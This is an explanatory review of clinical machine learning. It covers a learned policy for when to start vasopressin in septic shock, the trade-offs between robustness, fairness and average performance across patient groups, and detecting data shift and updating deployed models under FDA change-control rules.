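*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025) is the most prominent recent study of a learned sepsis policy. The researchers studied when a patient already on norepinephrine should start vasopressin, a narrower question than the AI Clinician's developers had taken on. They trained their rule on 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Each hour, for up to five days, the rule could start vasopressin or wait. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose.

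They then compared the rule with what doctors had done for 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Typical norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Typical time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Typical lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' hourly decisions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). Importance sampling also favoured the rule, though not clearly among the 628 California patients held back for testing.

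This study is large and its checks are unusually thorough, but the results of those checks leave plenty of room for doubt. At least 64% of the patients whom the rule would have started on vasopressin never received it, so the records contain no direct evidence of how they would have done on it. When the researchers reduced γ from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally. Doctors have no medical reason to prefer one-hour steps to two-hour ones, so a real benefit should not depend much on that choice.

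Kalimouttou and colleagues also calculated that, to explain the whole result, a hidden confounder would have to be linked both to care that matched the rule and to survival, by a ratio of about 1.46 each. By the same formula, ratios of about 1.27 would be enough to remove statistical significance. The records didn't include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess, and either could plausibly have an effect of that size.

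Earlier trials are another reason for caution. *ABC'S of AI*, a clinicians' guide to reading AI studies, notes that patients in randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs had 0.95 times the usual risk of death, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. The apparent benefit in the JAMA study is larger than those trials would lead us to expect. Good timing could explain the difference, but so could confounding. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah said the JAMA study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

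Other observational studies have reached different conclusions. One, summarised in SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, linked survival to how severe the shock was when vasopressin was started, rather than to how early it was started. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25. Mortality was 31% among patients treated according to the protocol and 53% among the others. But the second group included both 19 patients who started too early and 38 who should have started and didn't, so we can't tell from the gap which mistake was worse. Following almost any sensible protocol might be associated with survival if doctors depart from it mainly when a patient is unusually ill.

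The same doubt applies to VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings. Nobody assigned patients to follow its advice, but those whose care was closer to it had 5.0 more days off the ventilator in a group of 283 and 3.1 more in an outside group of 1,011, according to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026).

### A randomised test of earlier treatment

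A trial can remove the confounding by randomizing when treatment starts. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternated monthly between starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 µg/kg/min and starting it at 0.4 µg/kg/min, with the first month's threshold chosen at random. Doctors could override the threshold for individual patients. The researchers expected about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 28-day mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%.

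*Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported on a randomised study from Salt Lake City that is almost certainly this trial. Starting vasopressin earlier did not improve mortality or other outcomes.

This is the best evidence so far on whether earlier is better. It counts against the simplest reading of the JAMA study but doesn't rule out a modest benefit. A 19% reduction in the odds of death would lower mortality from 33% to about 28.5%, and a trial of the planned size would have had roughly a two in three chance of detecting that. The conversion is approximate because the JAMA odds ratio compares decisions hour by hour.

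The trial also didn't test the learned rule, which uses lactate, organ failure and time since shock began as well as the norepinephrine dose. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared three simple rules with doctors' decisions, and all three did worse. Those rules waited for a high lactate level, a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, or low blood pressure at least 12 hours into shock. None was an early fixed threshold like the trial's 0.1, so the study couldn't separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of choosing the right moment for each patient. If starting early doesn't help on average, either the choice of moment matters a great deal or much of the 19% came from confounding. I think confounding is more likely, given how easily the result lost significance.

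A trial that randomly assigns doctors to see the rule's advice or not could settle this. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers planned to use the model in real clinical settings, but no results seem to have appeared. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* lists a registered Cleveland Clinic pilot with about 300 patients, in which software in the hospital's record system randomly assigns early or standard vasopressin. The pilot bases timing on the norepinephrine dose rather than the learned rule, but a hospital could use similar software to compare the rule with a fixed threshold.

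## How much average performance does robustness cost?

Trying to improve a model's performance for the patients it serves worst can make it less accurate for everyone else. The drop in accuracy can range from none to substantial, depending on why the model performed badly for those patients. In many tests on medical data, worst-group training has slightly lowered average performance without helping the worst group.

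### When there has to be a trade-off

A trade-off is unavoidable when a model has to give the same prediction to patients whose risks differ, as with hospitals A (10%) and B (50%) in the earlier example. It disappears if the model can use the hospital as a feature.

*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect of including ethnicity in a diabetes model built from the records of 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a British research database. Without ethnicity as a predictor, the model underestimated risk in Asian and Black people. Adding it gave the Asian group a benefit equivalent to preventing 32 more cases per 10,000 people, and every ethnic group was still better off with the new model than with no prevention programme.

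The trade-off can also be small if the model trained for average performance relied on an accidental cue, such as the mark on one hospital's X-rays. A model that ignores the mark may lose some accuracy at the original hospitals, but it should do better wherever the mark is misleading. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested several remedies for such cues, partly on medical images. On most datasets, worst-group training raised accuracy averaged across groups, though methods that use explanations of the model's decisions usually raised it more.

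### The price of insurance

Suppose one prediction has to serve both hospitals. Average-loss training gave a prediction of 0.14 when B supplied 10% of the patients, and minimising the worst regret gave 0.30. The table also includes 0.20 as a compromise.

| Prediction | Average regret if B supplies 10% | If B supplies 30% | If B supplies 50% | Regret at the worse-served hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
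| 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.066 | 0.130 |
| 0.20 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| 0.30 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

If B supplies a share *b* of the patients, the average regret is 0.0016 + 0.128*b* for a prediction of 0.14 and 0.04 for a prediction of 0.30, whatever *b* is. The two are equal when *b* is 30%, so the robust prediction of 0.30 has lower average regret only if B supplies more than 30% of the patients.

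If the mix of patients stays the same, the robust prediction does worse than the non-robust one by an average of 0.026 per patient. It does better by 0.026 if B's share rises to 50%, and by 0.090 if the model ends up serving only patients like B's. Suppose the developer thinks that either the mix will stay the same or the model will move entirely to hospitals like B. The robust prediction then does better on average if the chance of the move is above 22%, which makes B's expected share more than 30%. If the chance is lower, the developer needs another reason to choose it, such as wanting to avoid a very bad result at any hospital.

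Partial robustness sacrifices much less average performance. Moving from 0.14 to 0.20 raises the average loss by less than 0.004 and lowers the regret at B by 0.04. Moving from 0.20 to 0.30 raises the average loss by another 0.022 and lowers the regret at B by only 0.05 more. A developer can achieve partial robustness by minimising the average loss subject to a limit on the worst regret.

*Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* describes a different attempt to protect average performance, which adds the whole cohort to worst-group training as an extra group. As the formula is written, this can't change the objective, because the whole cohort's loss is never larger than its worst group's.

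How much utility patients lose to robustness also depends on the treatment threshold. At the earlier threshold of 20%, only the robust prediction leads to treatment. Robustness then lowers utility by an average of 0.30 points when B supplies 10% of the patients and has no net effect on average utility when B supplies 25%. At a threshold of 10% or 35%, both predictions lead to the same treatment decision, so robustness neither lowers patients' utility nor protects them.

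### Tests on health records and X-rays

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is the main test on health records. They used records of 212,140 Stanford patients and about 52,000 patients in two intensive-care databases. They predicted death in hospital for all patients, and also long stays and readmission for the Stanford patients. They grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity. They compared training on all patients to minimize average loss with training separate models for each group, sampling the groups equally, choosing the model that performed best on its worst group, and five versions of worst-group training.

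These alternatives rarely beat average-loss training for any group. One likely reason is that the Stanford models already had age, sex and race among their inputs, so they could give different groups different predictions. If a method improves performance for none of the groups, it can't beat average-loss training overall, however the mix of those groups changes. We can't tell from this study how the methods would perform at a new hospital, because the test patients came from the same databases as the training patients.

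In the Stanford test of predicting death, worst-group training reduced performance most when the groups were age bands. Death rates ranged from 0.6% at ages 30–44 to 4.1% at 75 and over, and groups with more deaths generally had higher losses, even if the model ranked their patients well. AUROC and calibration worsened, particularly for younger patients. The version of worst-group training that first subtracted the loss due to each group's death rate reduced performance least, which supports training on regret instead of raw loss.

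Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) got more encouraging results in *Change is Hard*. They trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets, four of them medical. The table gives accuracy in the worst group when the methods weren't given each patient's group. Worst-group training and reweighting therefore balanced the outcomes, such as "sick" and "well", instead of the groups.

| Dataset | Average loss | Worst-group training | Simple reweighting |
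|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 42% | 75% | 74% |
| Chest X-rays, several sites | 50% | 59% | 61% |
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 69% | 67% | 67% |
| Clinical notes | 80% | 84% | 84% |

The gain on CheXpert is large, but simply giving the rarer outcome more weight achieved almost all of it. When to stop training also mattered. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy left CheXpert's worst group 31 points below the best result available. The gap was only 0.4 points when training stopped at the highest accuracy for the worse-predicted outcome.

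Across the benchmark, the methods helped when a cue was misleading or an outcome was rare. They did little for groups with few training patients and made results worse for groups with none, which is a serious limitation for a hospital whose patients are not represented in the training data.

### Do newer tests agree?

The newer evidence mostly supports Pfohl and colleagues. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared bias-reduction methods with carefully tuned average-loss training on seven image datasets. Worst-group training made both groups worse off in five of the seven and improved both in one. Randomly altering the training images, a standard way to make models less sensitive to irrelevant details, passed the test of harming neither group in all seven. Two of the datasets contain skin images, and the model has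 to identify which show cancer:

| Training method | Grouped by age: overall AUROC | Worst group | Grouped by skin tone: overall AUROC | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.884 | 0.847 | 0.897 | 0.884 |
| Worst group | 0.877 | 0.840 | 0.907 | 0.901 |
| Average loss, altered images | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.913 | 0.902 |

These differences are small, and worst-group training did help both groups in the skin-tone data. But altering the images did at least as well there and didn't require recording patients' skin tone.

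Some studies report better results within groups without a loss of average performance. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that a modified form of worst-group training lowered the loss in all nine groups when applied to a large language model, although the groups were categories of text, not of patients. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* describes a correction for groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex together. The correction reduced calibration error within groups by 22% in one set of records and 28% in another, without lowering AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk.

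*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) also found no explicit trade-off, since accuracy in the worst group rose along with average accuracy. But its average weights every group equally, so a group with 1% of the patients counts as much as one with 90%. That average could rise even if accuracy fell slightly for most patients.

Pfohl and colleagues suggested collecting more data for badly served groups, but this is also unreliable. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 patients from one of 12 American hospitals, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, adding data from any source raised accuracy overall and for white and Black patients but lowered it for patients of other ethnicities. Neither the number of added patients from a group, nor their share of the new data, nor their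 similarity to the hospital's own patients predicted whether the group would benefit. Adding data worked best when they also recalibrated the model.

### Levelling down

Many fairness methods try to narrow the gap between groups instead of improving performance for the worst-served group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises the field for levelling down, which means closing the gap by making the better-served group, or every group, worse off.

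In their diabetes study, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues considered a policy of picking 5% of people at random for the prevention programme. This narrowed the gap between the white and Asian groups by the equivalent of 25 cases per 10,000 people, but it harmed both groups by enrolling many people who didn't need the programme.

Levelling down also happens with real methods. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), forcing groups to have similar error rates reduced performance for all of them. A 2026 study of opioid treatment, *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, found that adjusting thresholds narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between Black and white patients but sometimes raised the rate for both groups.

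In other cases, one group gains and another loses. *Intra-Session recurrence in intradialytic hypotension prediction* describes the use of adversarial training on models that predict drops in blood pressure during dialysis. This method penalises a model if a patient's group can be inferred from its internal calculations.

| AUROC | Higher usual blood pressure | Lower usual blood pressure | All patients |
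|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.754 | 0.843 | 0.824 |
| With adversarial training | 0.805 | 0.799 | 0.787 |
| Original model plus earlier drops in the session | 0.850 | 0.888 | 0.879 |

Adversarial training almost closed the gap between the two groups but lowered overall AUROC by 0.037. Overall AUROC fell below the AUROC within either group because it also depends on how the model ranks patients from one group against patients from the other. Giving the model information about earlier drops in the same session worked much better for both groups, though it left a wider gap. A hospital that judged these models only by the gap would therefore choose adversarial training, even though it performed worse for both groups.

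Small groups make such comparisons unreliable. In *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, the test sets had only 9 to 13 diabetic patients over 50, so one more correct diagnosis could raise sensitivity in that group by about 10 percentage points. The method narrowed the gap in three of five random splits of the data, widened it in one and made no difference in the other.

### Do the gains last at a new hospital?

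Narrowing the gap in error rates between patient groups at the original hospital may not narrow it at a new one. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In Boston, the rates at which models trained for average performance missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Worst-group and adversarial training could close this gap with little change in AUROC.

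Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a way of grouping patients, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another three, the gaps in Boston were only weakly related to the gaps elsewhere.

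Moving a model to a new hospital can affect one group of patients more than another. One model trained on Californian X-rays mislabelled sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men. A developer with only the Californian data could not have predicted this from the small gap between the sexes there. On average, choosing models whose internal calculations revealed less about patients' age, sex and race gave smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the models with the smallest gap in the original data.

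### One model for everyone, or a model matched to the hospital?

A hospital that knows something about its own patients may not need a model designed to work everywhere if it can select one that suits them. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied both approaches in patients from six centres in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. Among those who had surgery alone, the share alive without a recurrence after five years ranged from 22% to 62%.

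These differences badly affected calibration. A model trained at Johns Hopkins, where recurrence was common, had an average calibration error below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, which had similar recurrence rates. In Graz, where recurrence was much less common, the error was nearly 0.35. If the developers had tested the model only in Rotterdam and Yokohama, they could have concluded that it worked everywhere.

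To build a model that does well on average, the researchers reweighted the training patients so that their risks resembled those in a published meta-analysis. This improved average calibration at other centres for three of the five surgery-only training groups and four of the five groups that also had chemotherapy. The C-index barely changed, so the models ranked patients by risk about as well as before.

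The matched approach used the model from the centre whose five-year results were closest to the new hospital's. In the surgery-only groups, this model always had the best or second-best calibration of those available. Matching also improved net benefit. At Johns Hopkins, the models from Rotterdam and Yokohama were more useful than treating everyone or nobody over a wide range of thresholds, while the models from the two lower-risk centres offered little or no benefit.

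However, good calibration didn't guarantee a useful model. The Graz model was well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic, but it predicted a risk between 20% and 45% for nearly everyone, and using it was hardly better than treating everyone.

Matching seems better when a hospital knows its own recurrence rate, and the average model seems better when it doesn't. But a hospital that knows its rate could also adjust another model's predictions to fit that rate, which might remove much of the advantage of matching. Bertsimas and colleagues recommend matching mainly for hospitals that can't recalibrate a model or build their own.

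### Costs in AUROC and in net benefit

AUROC can hide both the harms and the benefits of protecting a group. In the chest X-ray study, models with smaller gaps between groups often had similar AUROCs, but for some diagnoses they had lower average precision (positive predictive value averaged over many thresholds). For the "no finding" label, their calibration also differed more between groups. *Change is Hard* found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision for the outcome they predicted least reliably.

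An invented example shows why. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are sick, and a hospital lowers a model's alert threshold to catch more of them:

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients identified | 40% | 75% |
| Well patients identified | 97% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 29% |
| Net benefit per 1,000, false alarms weighted at one-fifth | 35 | 39 |
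| Net benefit per 1,000, false alarms weighted at one-half | 27 | −15 |

If we treat sick and well patients as the two groups, worst-group accuracy almost doubles and average accuracy falls by 12 points. AUROC doesn't change. Whether patients are better off depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

According to *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Pfohl and colleagues found in a separate 2022 paper that building fairness into training typically did not increase net benefit, and they recommended adjusting thresholds after training instead.

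Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues show that limited capacity can create a trade-off between groups even with a good model. If a health system has enough scans for everyone above the best threshold, it can use the best model and threshold for each group, and no group has to lose. But if it can scan only 3% of people for lung cancer, giving more scans to the most deprived fifth leaves fewer for others.

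A way of sharing out the scans is efficient if no alternative is better both overall and for the most deprived fifth. Choosing between the efficient options changed the overall benefit by up to 0.8 per 10,000 people and the most deprived fifth's benefit by up to 4.2 per 10,000. The researchers call the overall difference very small. It is small in absolute terms, but 0.8 is at least 30% of the whole programme's benefit without a cap, which was at most about 2.7 per 10,000.

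### The average, the worst-off or a minimum standard?

Health systems still have to decide whose losses matter most. The argument for maximizing average performance is that every patient counts equally, so a model should do as much good as possible in total. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society would choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. If that person knew that 90% of patients went to hospital A, they would choose the prediction of 0.14. But patients at hospital B, who bear nearly all the loss, may not accept this reasoning.

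The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people who didn't know their place in society would protect the worst-off. The dispute over his argument resembles the one between Bayesians and followers of maximin over how to treat a single patient. But Rawls wrote in 1974 that he meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, not for small-scale questions such as how a doctor should treat patients.

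Improving worst-group performance may also fail to protect the worst-off, because the group a model predicts worst may not be the one in the worst health. At Stanford, Pfohl and colleagues' model trained for average performance had an AUROC of 0.73 both for patients under 30 and for those aged 75 and over, although the older group was about six times as likely to die in hospital. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues avoid this problem by factoring each group's disease prevalence into its score.

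*OxEnsemble* (2025) supports a third option, a minimum standard for every group. A hospital might require a sepsis alert to catch at least 60% of cases in each group, then choose the qualifying model with the highest net benefit. This rule gives developers no reason to level down, because making one group worse off never helps another reach the minimum. It also lets them aim for partial robustness, which in the two-hospital example sacrificed the least average performance for the robustness gained.

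Setting the minimum still requires judgement, because one that is too low protects nobody and the model may never reach one that is too high for a group with poor data. The hospital could then keep that group on usual care instead of rejecting the model for everyone. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* gives neither fairness nor accuracy automatic priority, and argues that the acceptable loss of performance depends on how that loss affects patients' well-being.

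One way to reach a minimum is to lower the alert threshold for a group whose disease the model often misses. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* recommends this where the follow-up is low-risk, the potential benefit is high and a person checks each referral. Its example is bowel cancer screening, where a specialist nurse assesses whether patients are fit for a colonoscopy. The case for lowering the threshold is much weaker if a false alarm leads straight to surgery or a toxic drug.

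## Can hospitals rely on detecting change and updating the model?

Hospitals can rely on detection and updating if a change is gradual or shows up quickly in the records, but not if it is sudden and its effects take months to appear. A hospital using this approach accepts that the model will become less accurate, monitors it for problems and updates it when they appear, instead of preparing it for every plausible population. This avoids guarding against changes that never happen, but some patients will get worse care before anyone notices the problem.

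### Watching inputs and outcomes

A hospital can check a model's inputs as soon as staff record them. Suppose an emergency department sees 300 patients a day, and 10% normally have no blood count when the model runs. If a slower laboratory raises that share to 20%, one day's records are enough to show it, because chance alone rarely moves the daily share by more than 3 or 4 percentage points.

Many changes in inputs are harmless. A hospital that tests each of 100 inputs at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five false alarms each time it runs the tests, even if none of the inputs has changed. Input checks can also miss concept shift, for example if a new drug halves the death rate among patients who look the same as before.

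Tracking outcomes is more relevant but slower. Suppose a hospital has 30 sepsis cases a week and its alert normally catches 60% of them. Measuring sensitivity to within 10 percentage points takes 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96 / 0.10)², or about 92 cases. Collecting them takes about three weeks, and the hospital then has to wait for staff to confirm who had sepsis.

Even 92 cases are too few to detect a drop in sensitivity reliably. If sensitivity fell from 60% to 50%, about half of all samples that size would still be within the margin of error around 60%. An 80% chance of detecting the drop would require about 190 cases, which would take more than six weeks to collect. A small hospital with three cases a week would need over a year. For a ten-year heart-risk calculator, the full results for patients assessed in 2026 won't be available until 2036.

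### The Toronto study

Monitoring a model's predictions is a compromise, since predictions are available immediately and change only if the inputs the model relies on change. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, using records of 143,049 patients on general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. Each day, their model used 91 features to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

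The detector works like this:

1. Train the model on the old patients.
2. Run it on a sample of old patients and a sample of new ones, and keep the predictions.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets of predictions are, using a test called maximum mean discrepancy.
4. Flag a shift if chance would rarely produce so large a difference.

None of these steps needs the new patients' outcomes. The researchers used the outcomes afterwards to find out which shifts did harm.

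| Change | Did the detector flag it? | Largest reported falls in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| From academic to community hospitals | No | |
| From community to academic hospitals | Yes | 0.05 in patients aged 65 and over |
| More sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) | No | |
| Change in the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) | Yes | 0.26 in nervous system diseases |
| Change in the number of D-dimer tests (for blood clots) | Yes | 0.16 in digestive diseases |
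| COVID-19 | Only in April 2020 | |

The detector also flagged differences in age and in whether patients came from nursing homes, but none between men and women. The troponin result is encouraging, because a detector that monitored every input might have raised an alarm over a new test that hardly affected the predictions. The drops within disease groups are less certain, since the researchers compared many groups. Whether a shift was harmful could also depend on the measure. Among younger patients, moving the model from community to academic hospitals raised AUROC by 0.07 but lowered average precision by 0.26.

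Subasri and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was transfer learning, which means training a model on data from several hospitals and then fine-tuning it for the hospital that will use it. Training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Fine-tuning by type of hospital helped at every site except one, which did best when the researchers left out another hospital's data. But fine-tuning on more community data steadily worsened performance at the academic hospitals, so a hospital group that shares one model should test it at every site after each update.

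The other remedy, retraining whenever the detector found a shift, worked better than updating at fixed intervals in a simulation from March 2019 to August 2020. The best version spaced its updates 120 days apart and trained on the previous 60 days of patients. Longer training made the model overfit the new patients and forget what it had learned from earlier ones.

The paper reports that retraining raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the original model unchanged. That is hard to believe because AUROC can't exceed 1, so the original model would have had to score 0.56 or less, yet it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the disease groups described. The study supports updating but doesn't give a usable estimate of the benefit. The researchers also appear to have chosen the update settings using the same 18 months of data they used for testing, which would make the results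 look better than a hospital could expect.

### Early warnings in the Boston records

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, examined whether changes in data coincide with changes in model performance. They used 239,246 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital, covering 2008 to 2019. They trained a separate model on each year's patients to predict death in hospital, then tested each model on all 12 years.

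They grouped the years by how similar the patients' data were, and then by how similarly the models performed. Both methods split the period in two at almost the same point, around the time the hospital moved from a diagnosis coding system with about 13,000 codes to one with 68,000. Models generally did best when their training and test years were on the same side of the change, even though the researchers had merged the codes into broad categories. The death rate stayed stable, so prevalence shift doesn't explain the split.

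This is good evidence that a change in recording can damage a model, but weak evidence that a detector would give early warning. A useful warning would have to come before performance fell, and the study has only 12 yearly data points, one large break, and admission dates blurred by up to a year to protect privacy. A hospital would know when it was changing its coding system, so a detector is more useful for changes that nobody announces, such as the missing and late inputs that Kopanitsa linked to worsening calibration.

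### Recalibrate, move the threshold, retrain or switch off?

Recalibration, which rescales the predicted risks, is the simplest repair. If only the sepsis rate has changed, the hospital multiplies each patient's predicted odds by the new odds of sepsis divided by the old. If the rate falls from 7.1% to 2.2%, the multiplier is 0.29, and a predicted risk of 30% becomes 11%. With 92 recent sepsis cases, the hospital can estimate its new rate to within about a fifth of its true value.

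For a simple alert, changing the threshold can work as well as recalibrating the scores. Raising the threshold from 10% to 27% on the old scores would flag exactly the same patients as recalibrating the scores and keeping the threshold at 10%. Recalibration is better if doctors read the risk itself. Neither change helps if the model has become worse at ranking patients.

Local retraining can improve the ranking, but someone has to label new cases and check that the model still works on the old ones. Ong and colleagues took the eye-scan model that had learned only from healthy eyes and retrained it on newly labelled scans of diseased ones. In their example, the retrained model's outline of the eye's layers nearly matched the one drawn by hand. For a different scanner, they used an existing model to label the new images and trained a second model on those labels, adding distortions during training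 to make it less sensitive to the choice of scanner. They leave open how many labelled scans a hospital needs for such repairs.

Switching the model off makes sense when its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. The sepsis alert in the first section was worth 240 points per 10,000 patients where sepsis was common and −64 where it was rare. If a hospital can't tell which is true of its own patients, leaving the alert on is better on average unless the chance that sepsis is rare is above 240 / (240 + 64), or 79%. If the software instead started a toxic drug, and a fault would lose 2,000 points rather than 64, the hospital should switch it off once the chance of a fault passed 11%, without waiting for statistically significant evidence of one.

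### How a model changes its own data

When hospitals act on a model's predictions, they can change patients' outcomes, and so change the records they later use to test and retrain the model. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would need intensive care without early treatment, and early treatment prevents this for 10 of them. The records then show 20 correct alerts instead of 30, so the alert looks less accurate because the treatment it prompted worked.

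A harmful model can look more accurate for the same reason. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with a good prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to the patients it helps most.

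Here is the example with invented numbers, for 100 patients with each kind of tumour:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC for predicting survival | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet AUROC rises because the gap between the groups has widened. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would think the model had improved.

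Conversely, a helpful model can look useless once doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a heart-risk calculator divides untreated patients into two equal groups, with risks of 20% and 10%. Doctors then treat the high-risk group and halve its risk. Both groups now have a 10% risk, and AUROC falls from 0.60 to 0.50 because treatment has removed the difference the model was predicting.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when a change in AUROC indicates harm, for a simplified setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the mix of patients stays the same, and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

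| Whom the model selects for treatment | Treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Checking calibration doesn't solve the problem, because the same work also proves that a model in this setting that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and other things change at the same time, so a hospital shouldn't use the table as a routine test. The work contains simulations but no patient data, though it does show that good accuracy after deployment doesn't prove that a model is helping.

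Naive retraining can make matters worse. In the radiotherapy example, a retrained model would predict a 20% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, instead of 40%. Withholding treatment would seem even more justified, and the new records would contain no treated patients for comparison. In the heart example, the retrained model would predict a 10% risk for both groups. If doctors treated only patients with a predicted risk above 15%, they would stop treating the first group, its risk would return to 20%, and the next retraining would start the cycle again.

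To avoid this, developers need to record who was treated and estimate each patient's risk under each treatment, as Van Geloven and colleagues recommend. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have it. The Toronto simulation couldn't reveal any of these problems, because it used past records and its predictions affected nobody's care.

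### The rules on updates in late 2026

In the United States, a manufacturer must generally ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission again if a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it get permission for specific future changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

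- **Description of modifications:** what the manufacturer will change, how often, and whether the change will apply everywhere or only at certain hospitals.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined.

The protocol should identify what triggers retraining, such as drift or a certain amount of new data. The manufacturer should test each update against the original and latest versions, and should not release an update that fails the criteria set in advance. The agency will also consider automatic updates and suggests setting limits on them. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application.

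The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), reissued in August 2025, keeps the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, and it concentrates on whether the updated device performs as intended. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that monitoring centred on predictive performance can miss self-fulfilling harm.

Rules for generative AI, which includes chatbots, are less settled. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper seeking views on topics that included monitoring generative AI devices after sale (FDA, 2026). The paper received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). New guidance on AI is also among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

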